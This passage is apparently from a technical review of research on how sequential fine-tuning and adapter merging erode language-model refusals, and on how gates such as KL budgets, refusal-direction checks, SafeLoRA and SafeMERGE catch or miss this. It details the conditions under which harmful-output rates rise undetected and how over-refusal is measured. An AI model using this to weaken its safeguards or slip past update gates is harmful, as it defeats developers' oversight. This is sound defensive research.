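Drift can happen even when every round trains on the same task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split the code examples into three parts and fine-tuned on one part after another, which raised the harmful-output rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single fine-tune on the same number of code examples, with the same number of weight updates, had raised it by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training into three rounds seems to have increased drift for Mistral but not for Llama, though each figure comes from one run.

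Gemma-2-9B, added as a check, was more resistant. Its rate, averaged over the six orders, rose from 2.1% to 8.5%, and its worst order ended at 15.4%. None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters, and they already differ enough that any forecast for a bigger model is risky.

Fine-tuning also made Mistral and Llama less likely to refuse harmless requests. One over-refusal test used 500 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Llama refused 72.4% of them, and after three fine-tunes it refused 12.3% on average. A gate that measured only over-refusal would have recorded a big improvement even though harmful outputs rose almost sixfold.

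### Why the order mattered

Final rates ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. Much of the difference depended on which task came last. Llama's final rate averaged 47.7% when science questions came last and 22.1% when code did.

However, each task's effect depended on its place in the order. As Llama's first task, science questions raised the rate by only 4.6 points, the smallest first step in the table, but after summaries and code they raised it by 21.7 points. Code raised the rate by 24.6 points as the first task and lowered it by 14.2 points after summaries and science. A developer therefore can't test each fine-tune separately on the original model and add up the results.

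Little of this is due to chance. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the sequence of code, then summaries, then science with three random seeds (which change details such as the shuffling of examples), the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. With a second seed on Mistral, the average rate was again highest when science came last and lowest when code came last, although the gap shrank from 13 points to 8.

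Eight of the 24 second and third fine-tunes in the table lowered the harmful-output rate. Some of these drops are too small to mean much, such as Llama's from 34.6% to 33.8%, a difference of two answers. But Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9%, or 36 fewer harmful answers, when it was fine-tuned on code after science and summaries.

The code fine-tune may have partly restored the model's refusals. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports a similar recovery in models that handle both images and text. Abilities that declined after training on a counting task recovered after a later fine-tune on something else, and the paper concludes that much of what seemed forgotten was only "temporarily inaccessible". A less encouraging possibility is that the model gives lower-quality answers to harmful requests after code training, so fewer of its answers count as harmful even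 though it refuses no more often. Measuring refusal rates on the same requests after every step would help to separate these explanations.

Either way, the drops are a problem for a gate that compares each update with the latest accepted version. Such a gate would accept Llama's fine-tune on code, which followed fine-tunes on summaries and science, because it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 38.8% to 24.6%. Yet the resulting model still gave harmful answers four times as often as the original.

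Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found no such order effect in *SafeAnchor*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in all six orders, with nearly the same training settings and five seeds per order. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias. Without protection, the score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 whatever the order, and it varied less between orders than between seeds.

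Averaging can hide an order effect, but probably not one this big. If refusals had varied by about 32 points, as Llama-3-8B's harmful outputs did, the score would have varied by almost 11 points rather than 4.4. The effect more likely depends on the model and on which tasks it learns. The damage also built up differently. In the one order that Guo and colleagues tracked step by step, each fine-tune lowered the score by more than the last (13, 17 and then 18 points), and the score kept falling when they added two more domains.

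The position of safety training in the sequence also matters. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on nine pairs of tasks, each with one safety task and one ability task, in both orders. In every pair, the second round of training reduced performance on the first task more when the first task was the safety one. In one case, accuracy on questions about social bias fell by 43.5 points after training on school science, while science accuracy fell by 1.0 point in the opposite order. These results suggest that safety training holds up better as the last stage than as the first, but they are only indirect evidence about refusals, because the safety tasks involved skills such as spotting toxic statements rather than refusing requests.

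### Replay or imitation of the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two ways to protect refusals. In both, they mixed the same 500 replay examples into each task's 5,000 examples. The replay examples consisted of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. The researchers kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly.

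The first method, supervised replay, trains the model to produce the stored answers. The second, logit matching, trains it to respond to the replay examples as the original model did. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The complete training objective is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r\big)$$

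Here $f_\theta$ gives the current model's logits, $X$ and $Y$ are the new task's inputs and answers, $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the replay examples' inputs and answers, and $Z_r$ holds the original model's logits for the replay examples. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the model gives the right answers a high probability, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of logits. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four versions: neither method, supervised replay alone ($\beta=1$), logit matching alone ($\alpha=1$), or both.

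The two methods push the model towards different targets. If the original model starts its answer to a replayed request with a refusal 90% of the time, logit matching pushes the new model back towards 90% and stops there. Supervised replay keeps pushing it towards 100%.

The next table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders, with one seed. The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-Hard.

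| Training | Mistral, harmful outputs | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful outputs | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Neither method | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Logit matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both methods | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Logit matching prevented the drift, but it also preserved each model's existing faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless ones. A KL gate that compares each new version with the original model could even reject the version of Mistral trained with supervised replay, which moved far from the original because it stopped giving harmful answers.

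Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful outputs, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier set of 250 harmless requests, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 28.0% on Mistral and 24.9% on Llama. One likely reason is that training used every stored refusal nine times, with three passes over the data for each of three tasks. All these rates come from labels assigned by guard models, and no person checked a sample of them, but the main differences are too large for occasional labelling errors to explain.

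On Mistral, combining the two methods gave results between those of each method alone. On Llama, the combination kept harmful outputs low and reduced over-refusal on XSTest to 10.5%, well below the rate with supervised replay alone. The order of the fine-tunes also no longer made much difference, as final harmful-output rates across all six orders stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama.

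Using both methods together lowers the harmful-output rate by less than the sum of their separate reductions. On Mistral, supervised replay lowered the rate by 68.6 points when used alone, but by only 39.6 points when added to logit matching. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report this 29.0-point gap as an interaction between the methods. But adding the separate reductions would put Mistral's rate at about −22%, so at least 22 of the 29 points arise because a rate can't go below zero. On Llama, the same limit accounts for about 32 points of a 33.6-point gap.

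The replay runs also had slightly more weight updates than the unprotected ones, which might have affected the comparison. To check, the researchers ran unprotected fine-tuning with the same batches and number of updates as replay, but without any training signal from the replay examples. The average harmful-output rate changed by at most 3.3 points, far too little to explain the effect of replay.

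None of this showed up in the scores on the new tasks. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with every method. A developer who looked only at task scores would see four nearly identical models, although one gave harmful answers to 70% of the harmful requests and another refused 66% of the hard harmless ones.

The mix of replay examples gives some control over the balance between over-refusal and harmful outputs. With both methods in use, changing the mix from 70% harmful and 30% harmless examples to half of each lowered Mistral's over-refusal from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. Harmful outputs in the same two orders rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) when they added safety examples to a single fine-tune of Llama-2-7B.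 Refusals of harmful requests protected the model better than any other kind of safety example, but too many safety examples made it refuse harmless requests.

### Why logit matching looked better in an earlier test

Logit matching had looked more effective in a December 2025 paper, *Unforgotten Safety*. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and tested six remedies from continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and give helpful answers to 5,000 harmless ones. Then they fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: maths problems, judging film reviews as positive or negative, or code.

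| Method | Harmful outputs after maths | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Logit matching on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Replay with a step that erases less important weights' information | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM, which removes conflicts with the safety gradient | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Penalty on changing weights important for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
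| Matching internal states on the new task's data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Merging the safety and task updates afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Logit matching did well here, although accuracy on the maths problems fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%. The results are consistent with those on Mistral. Alssum and colleagues matched the logits of a model that had just gone through safety training, so staying close to it kept the fine-tuned model safe. The original Mistral model answered half of the harmful requests, and matching its logits preserved that behaviour. Developers should therefore check how safe a model is before matching its logits.

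Alssum and colleagues measured the effect of logit matching on over-refusal in a separate set of runs, where 10% of the new training data was harmful. With logit matching, the models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, against about 1% after plain fine-tuning. But the comparison leaves out the original safety-trained model, so the refusals may have come from its safety training rather than from logit matching.

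The penalty on changing important weights failed badly after the maths task, so restricting weight changes alone may not be enough to protect refusals. The methods that used stored safety examples during training did best, but they had an advantage because those examples came from the same collection as the original safety training. Each model learned only one new task, so the experiment can't show whether the protection would last through a sequence of tasks.

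### The refusal direction as a failed proxy

A signal inside the model that tracked safety would be useful to a gate. The refusal direction is an obvious candidate. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 chat models. It is a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, rather than in its weights. They calculated it as

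$$r = \text{average activation on harmful requests} - \text{average activation on harmless requests}$$

Removing this pattern from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

A fine-tune that leaves the direction unchanged might also leave the refusals unchanged. To test this, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the direction after each fine-tune and measured its cosine similarity to the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

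On Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 after unprotected fine-tuning and 0.72 after supervised replay, but the harmful-output rates were 69.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Logit matching kept the similarity at 0.98, with a harmful-output rate of 46.7%. A gate requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 would therefore accept the logit-matched model and reject the replay model, despite its much lower harmful-output rate. On Llama, too, supervised replay turned the direction further than unprotected fine-tuning did but led to far fewer harmful outputs.

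Supervised replay may also have changed how Llama refuses. When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations, the original Llama lost 69% of its refusals, the logit-matched version lost 71%, and the version with supervised replay lost only 6%. That last version's refusals must depend largely on something else, but it isn't clear what. The researchers used 60 harmful requests and looked at only one layer in each model, so a single direction in another layer might still control those refusals.

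A month later, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a more useful signal in a much larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They examined 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned once on harmless data without replay. They kept the original refusal direction rather than recalculating it, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along it just before the model began its answer. A median of 43% of the original separation remained in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 88% in the others.

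They also trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The models still represented the difference, but it affected their answers less. On requests from collections not used to train the classifiers, the separation was weaker even before fine-tuning and declined somewhat afterward, but most of the change came later, just before the answer. This counts against the idea that harmless fine-tuning removes a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

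The two studies are compatible. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that the direction moved more, and the model produced more harmful outputs, after unprotected fine-tuning than after logit matching. Movement of the direction stopped being a reliable sign of harmful outputs when supervised replay taught the model to refuse in a way that also changed the direction. Cao and colleagues did not test replay, so their measure could fail in the same way.

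Even without replay, a gate could not use one threshold for every model. In versions of Qwen3-32B that had become 11 to 20 points more compliant with harmful requests, the classifiers' separation, measured before the answer began, was still 57% to 76% of its original value. In five versions of Gemma-3-12B, it fell to between 42% and 50%, although compliance had risen by at most 8 points. A threshold of 55% would pass all the weakened Qwen models and block those five Gemma models.

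## What merging adapters does to safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each adapter on the model it would be merged into. When developers instead add together separately trained adapters, some of them downloaded from public collections, testing each adapter alone may not show how the merged model will behave.

### How two harmless adapters can make a harmful model

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when refusing scores higher than complying, and complies otherwise. The original model's margin in favor of refusing is 3, and each of two adapters lowers it by 2. With either adapter alone, the margin is 1 and the model still refuses, but with both it is −1 and the model complies.

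A test that tracked the margin would give some warning here, but adapters in different layers can also interact without any warning. Say that one layer outputs two numbers, $(h_1, h_2) = (3, 0)$, and the next layer computes the margin from them:

$$m = 1\cdot h_1 + 0\cdot h_2 = 3$$

Adapter A makes the first layer output (3, 2). The next layer gives $h_2$ zero weight, so the margin is still 3. Adapter B changes the next layer's weights from (1, 0) to (1, −2). It has no effect on its own either, because $h_2$ is zero without adapter A. With both adapters, the margin is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the merged model complies.

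For two successive weight matrices, leaving out the nonlinear steps between them, the general form is

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1 + \Delta_2\Delta_1$$

The last term exists only in the merged model. Halving both adapters halves the two middle terms but quarters the last one. In the example, this raises the margin back to 2.

### Faulty adapters and sound ones

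The damage from merging depends partly on the adapters being merged. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much its maths and coding declined. They did not measure safety, but they found that some of the adapters were faulty, which could distort any test of a merged model.

They propose two checks before any merge. The adapter's configuration file must name exactly the model that the adapter is to join, and the adapter's total change to the weights must be large enough to matter:

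$$\Big(\sum_{\ell}\lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/2} > 1$$

The sum runs over the adapted matrices $\ell$, $s$ is the adapter's scaling constant, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One adapter advertised for coding had a total of 0.02, so it did almost nothing. Another was listed for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Its total was 46, compared with 1 to 17 for the four adapters that passed.

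Merging four adapters, including both faulty ones, cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 21.7 points. Merging four adapters that passed the checks cut it by 9.2 points. Aharon and colleagues estimate that faulty adapters generally inflate the loss by roughly 10 points. Nearly all of the inflation came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-empty adapter instead lowered it by 0.3 points.

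The paper's explanation for the damage to maths is the mismatch between the adapter and the model. That is plausible, but the adapter was also almost three times as large as any other, and it might damage maths on Llama 3 too.

A KL gate could easily have accepted this adapter. On ten short prompts, the adapter's divergence from the original model was 0.10, compared with 0.42 for the maths adapter that passed both checks. Any budget between those values would have accepted the most damaging adapter and rejected a sound one.

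Unsuitable adapters are easy to find. In a random sample of 80 from public search results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, only six passed both checks. Most of the other 74 were made for a different model, often another version of Mistral, and may work well on that model.

Merging sound adapters also did damage. In the main experiment, merging the four that passed lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 62.8% to 44.5%. When the researchers repeated the merge and tested the model after adding each adapter, the GSM8K score fell by 2.2, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.4 points. A gate that compared each version with the previous one and allowed drops of up to four points would have accepted all four.

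The drop in maths score on Llama was close to the sum of the adapters' separate effects, which were −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. On Mistral, the drop was well below the sum. One adapter raised the maths score by 2.9 points and another lowered it by 13.3, but together they lowered it by only 5.1.

An adapter's label was also a poor predictor of its effect. The −4.7 on Llama came from the maths adapter. When Aharon and colleagues subtracted half of that adapter instead of adding all of it, the merged model's GSM8K score rose from 60.3% to 67.2%.

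Halving all four adapters brought the maths score back to 70.5% and raised the coding score to 56.1%. Shrinking them to 30% of full size raised the coding score further, to 59.8%, but lowered the maths score to 67.5%. So a smaller update is not always less damaging, which matters for gates that shrink adapters before rejecting them.

### Predicting the damage from the weights

In May 2026, *Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) tested several ways to predict the damage from merging without running the merged model. The tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that learned a series of tasks. They measured how much the models forgot of earlier tasks, but not whether they still refused harmful requests.

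One predictor was the size of the update. Another, which they call geometry conflict, compares the directions in which two updates act. For each update $\Delta$ they compute $C = \Delta^\top\Delta$, which records the input directions that the update responds to and how strongly. The conflict between two such matrices, after projection into a shared space, is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_1)+\mathrm{tr}(C_2)-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((C_1^{1/2}C_2C_1^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)}{\mathrm{tr}(C_1)+\mathrm{tr}(C_2)}$$

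where the trace, tr, adds up the strengths in all directions. The formula gives 0 for two updates with the same directions and strengths, and 1 for two that respond to entirely different directions.

Update size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering, so it has some value as a predictor, but a coarse one. Conflict between pairs of updates did worse, at 0.30. The best predictor, at 0.59, was the mismatch between the updates and the model's current state, which includes everything merged so far. That correlation reached 0.86 for the 14-billion-parameter model but was only 0.16 for the smallest model.

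$C$ is the same for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, so two updates that exactly cancel each other have a conflict of zero. A merge could therefore remove the entire effect of an earlier adapter and still be scored as perfectly compatible.

Adapters that each pass a check alone can fail together, so the merged model is what developers must test.

### Merging back with the original model

The same arithmetic can also undo damage. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model and then averaged its weights with those of the original:

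$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With an adapter, the fine-tuned weights are the original weights plus $BA$ (with its scaling constant), so this average is the original weights plus $\lambda BA$. Merging back is the same as shrinking the adapter, and it needs no safety data or further training.

Merging back reduced harmful outputs most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on conversations between doctors and patients. Fine-tuning had raised the harmful-output rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from zero to 30.06%, and merging back cut it to 0.32%. On another set, the rate had risen from 1.22% to 38.85% and fell to 4.06% after merging. The model's answers to patients stayed about as close to the reference answers, with a similarity score of 0.571 before merging and 0.574 after.

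Farn and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9, so at least a tenth of the update remained when about 99% of the harmful outputs on AdvBench were gone. Harm did not grow in proportion to the update, which is what one would expect if refusals stop only when a margin falls below zero, as in the first example above.

Merging back helped less on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on reasoning problems raised the model's harmful-output rate on the second set from 9.09% to 17.88%, and merging back lowered it only to 12.32%. After fine-tuning on tool use, merging back raised the rate slightly, from 8.08% to 9.39%.

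Part of the variation may come from how the researchers chose $\lambda$, which they tuned for the best task performance on held-out examples without looking at safety. On the second set, Llama's harmful-output rate after medical training was 23% and 24% with two other merging methods tuned the same way, compared with 4% with plain averaging. A developer who chose $\lambda$ with a limit on harmful outputs in mind might have got good results from all three methods.

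### SafeLoRA's projection

Merging back shrinks the whole update equally. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed changing only the layers that look dangerous. For each adapted weight matrix, they subtract the weights of the model before safety training from the weights after it:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

They take $V$ to represent safety. From it they build a matrix $C$ and compare the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with the version that $C$ produces:

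$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F},\qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W)$$

If the cosine similarity $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. This update gate acts on weights, layer by layer, so it needs no test prompts and never runs the model, unlike gates on outputs such as STABLE.

Hsu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.35, which changed 7 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat, or about 11%. They had trained the model to summarise chats on data that also contained 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered without a stock refusal phrase fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while its summary score dropped only from 50.7 to 49.8. For a model trained on summaries alone, the share fell from 9.70% to 3.94%.

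Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its matrices. After harmless training, these changes lowered the share only from 7.27% to 6.97%, while the summary score fell from 49.0 to 47.6.

The method may not work as described, for two reasons. $V$ contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to hold a conversation. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments also suggest that directions like those in $V$ matter for learning in general, not for safety in particular.

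The other reason is that $C$ rescales the update. Hsu and colleagues use $C$ as a fast substitute for an exact projection, which would keep the part of the update that lies along $V$ at full size. $C$ instead multiplies different directions by factors that add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F$, so for a matrix with $d$ rows the average factor is $\lVert V\rVert_F/d$. If $\lVert V\rVert_F$ were 10 and $d$ were 4096, that average would be 0.002. An update concentrated where $V$ is strongest would shrink less, but most others would nearly vanish, so "projecting" a layer may often amount to deleting its adapter.

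One of their own results fits this reading. They trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and then projected every layer. The resulting model answered 3.03% of harmful requests and scored 6.34 out of 10 for general ability, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the original model.

### SafeMERGE's selective replacement

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, kept SafeLoRA's way of finding suspect layers but changed the repair. They trained a second adapter on harmful requests with safe answers, using between 100 and 2,500 examples. Where a layer's similarity $\rho$ falls below the threshold, they replace its update with a blend of the two adapters:

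$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Layers above the threshold keep the task update unchanged. The safety adapter can be reused for other tasks on the same model.

The table shows harmful-output rates on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Merged back" is a version of Farn and colleagues' method.

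| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged back | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE changed only 28 to 34 adapter layers per model and had the lowest harmful-output rate of these repairs on all four models. Maths accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 27.0% on Llama-2 and rose slightly on the other three. Merging back preserved accuracy less reliably, cutting Qwen-2.5's from 77.0% to 65.7%. After fine-tuning on medical research questions, SafeMERGE again had lower harmful-output rates than SafeLoRA on every model.

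On three of the four models in the table, SafeMERGE's rate is below the original model's, so the safety adapter added new refusals as well as restoring lost ones. This makes the comparison with SafeLoRA uneven, because SafeLoRA uses no safety examples. It also raises the possibility of over-refusal, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw when they trained models on stored refusals. Djuhera and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an over-refusal rate, so a model that refused too often would look like a success.

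They tested whether the choice of layers matters. When they picked layers in Llama-3.1 by Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the update, maths accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harmful-output rate was 17.4%. With cosine similarity, the figures were 78.5% and 8.8%. Blending the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a stricter control, since it would show whether the similarity score finds the damaged layers or whether blending almost any 30 layers would work as well.

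### How much depends on the threshold

Djuhera and colleagues got their best results with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. Qwen-2 did best at 0.65, Llama-2 at 0.7 and Llama-3.1 at 0.75. Hsu and colleagues had used 0.35 on Llama-2 with the same similarity formula. The two groups used different adapters, tasks and repairs, so a developer can't simply copy a threshold from one paper.

In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried several thresholds for SafeLoRA on Mistral-7B. They took the saved adapters from one unprotected sequence (code, then summaries, then science questions), applied SafeLoRA's projection, and counted harmful answers to 240 requests.

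| Threshold | Harmful answers | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 121 | 50.4% |
| Original model, for comparison | 125 | 52.1% |

The first three settings had little or no effect, since the same sequence had ended at 76.2% without SafeLoRA. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 meant more layers were projected, yet harmful answers increased by 11. Only a threshold of 1.0 brought the rate down, and at that setting the gate is no longer selective, because a cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and every matrix gets projected. The result was close to the original model, as expected if projection mostly deletes the update.

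This experiment used one task order and one random seed, and it did not test the range between 0.5 and 1.0, where Djuhera and colleagues found their best settings. The procedure also put SafeLoRA at a disadvantage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained all three adapters before projecting any of them, so the second and third were added to a different model from the one they were trained on. Projecting each adapter before training the next would avoid this mismatch.

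On Llama-3-8B, averaged over three orders, a threshold of 0.5 did lower the harmful-output rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, but it raised over-refusal on the hard harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original Llama had rates of 5.8% and 72.4%, so SafeLoRA took the model a little over halfway back to its starting point on both measures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores after projection, so the model may also have lost much of what it learned from the three fine-tunes.

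## KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting and of harm

SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE evaluate an update using its weights. A gate can instead measure the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs, which has the advantage of requiring no guard model or definition of harm. But a KL gate is useful only if larger divergences correlate with more damage. Researchers have tested this mainly for general abilities and much less for refusals.

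### Forgetting in RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (September 2025) investigated why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, dozens of times with different settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with much larger drops in those scores.

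The quantity that best predicted the losses was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. The original comes first, so the average runs over what the original model would have written. Measuring on the new task is convenient, because developers always have those prompts, whereas nobody can list everything a model might forget.

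The closest fit came from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to answer any picture of a digit with a digit of the same parity (any even digit for a 4, for example). They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Over roughly 500 runs and checkpoints per training method, a curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). For the language model Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 71%, and they attributed the lower value to noisier estimates.

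In the toy network, KL in the opposite order predicted forgetting almost as well, at 0.93. Measures based on the weights or activations instead of the outputs did worse. The distance the weights had moved scored between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations scored 0.52 to 0.55.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy to test cause and effect. Any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many different ways of answering are perfectly accurate. They calculated which of these was closest in KL to the original network and used it to label the data for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on how far training moved the network from the original, not on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually stays close because it trains the model on its own answers,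 making the correct answers it already gives more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers that someone else wrote, which may be far from its own.

None of the six benchmarks measured refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no explanation for why a shift on one task should damage performance on others.

### A weaker link in a second study

A month later, Chen and colleagues tested the same measure on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles) in three ways: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Across the 18 results, KL had a correlation of 0.52 with the average loss on other tasks, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the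 variation.

KL did separate reinforcement learning from the rest. In all six combinations of model and task, it had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six. Some of the results would be awkward for any gate:

| Model, new task and training | KL | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
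| Qwen, general knowledge, supervised on own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen, general knowledge, supervised on the larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
| Llama, general knowledge, supervised on own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | 0.6-point gain |

A KL budget of 20 would accept the first Qwen model, which lost 14 points, and reject the two trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning, which lost almost nothing. Most of the variation in KL comes from the task. Supervised fine-tuning gave values from 797 to 1,255 on the puzzles but no higher than 49 on general knowledge. One likely reason is that KL per response adds up over every token, so tasks with long answers score higher. A budget that works for one task is therefore unreliable for the next,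 which matters in sequential fine-tuning, where the task changes every round.

### KL on harmful requests, token by token

Measuring KL on harmful requests is a sensible way to test whether it tracks harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so in *DataShield*, as part of a study of which harmless training examples weaken refusals. They first computed a "compliance direction", the average difference in a model's activations between harmful answers and refusals to the same 100 requests. Then they scored each example in Alpaca and Dolly by how much further its answer lay along that direction than the model's own answer would have. To save compute, they approximated the position of the model's own answer.

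The scores predicted harm well. The original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.9% of one set of harmful requests. The rate was 39.7% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples and 0.3% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring. In Dolly, the high-risk examples were mostly open-ended questions with long answers, while classification was common among the low-risk ones. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Bach and colleagues found when they ranked examples by gradient size.

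Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the original at every token position on the same harmful requests. Fine-tuning on low-risk examples kept the divergence very small at every position, while high-risk examples caused large shifts, especially in the first few tokens, where much of refusal training has its effect.

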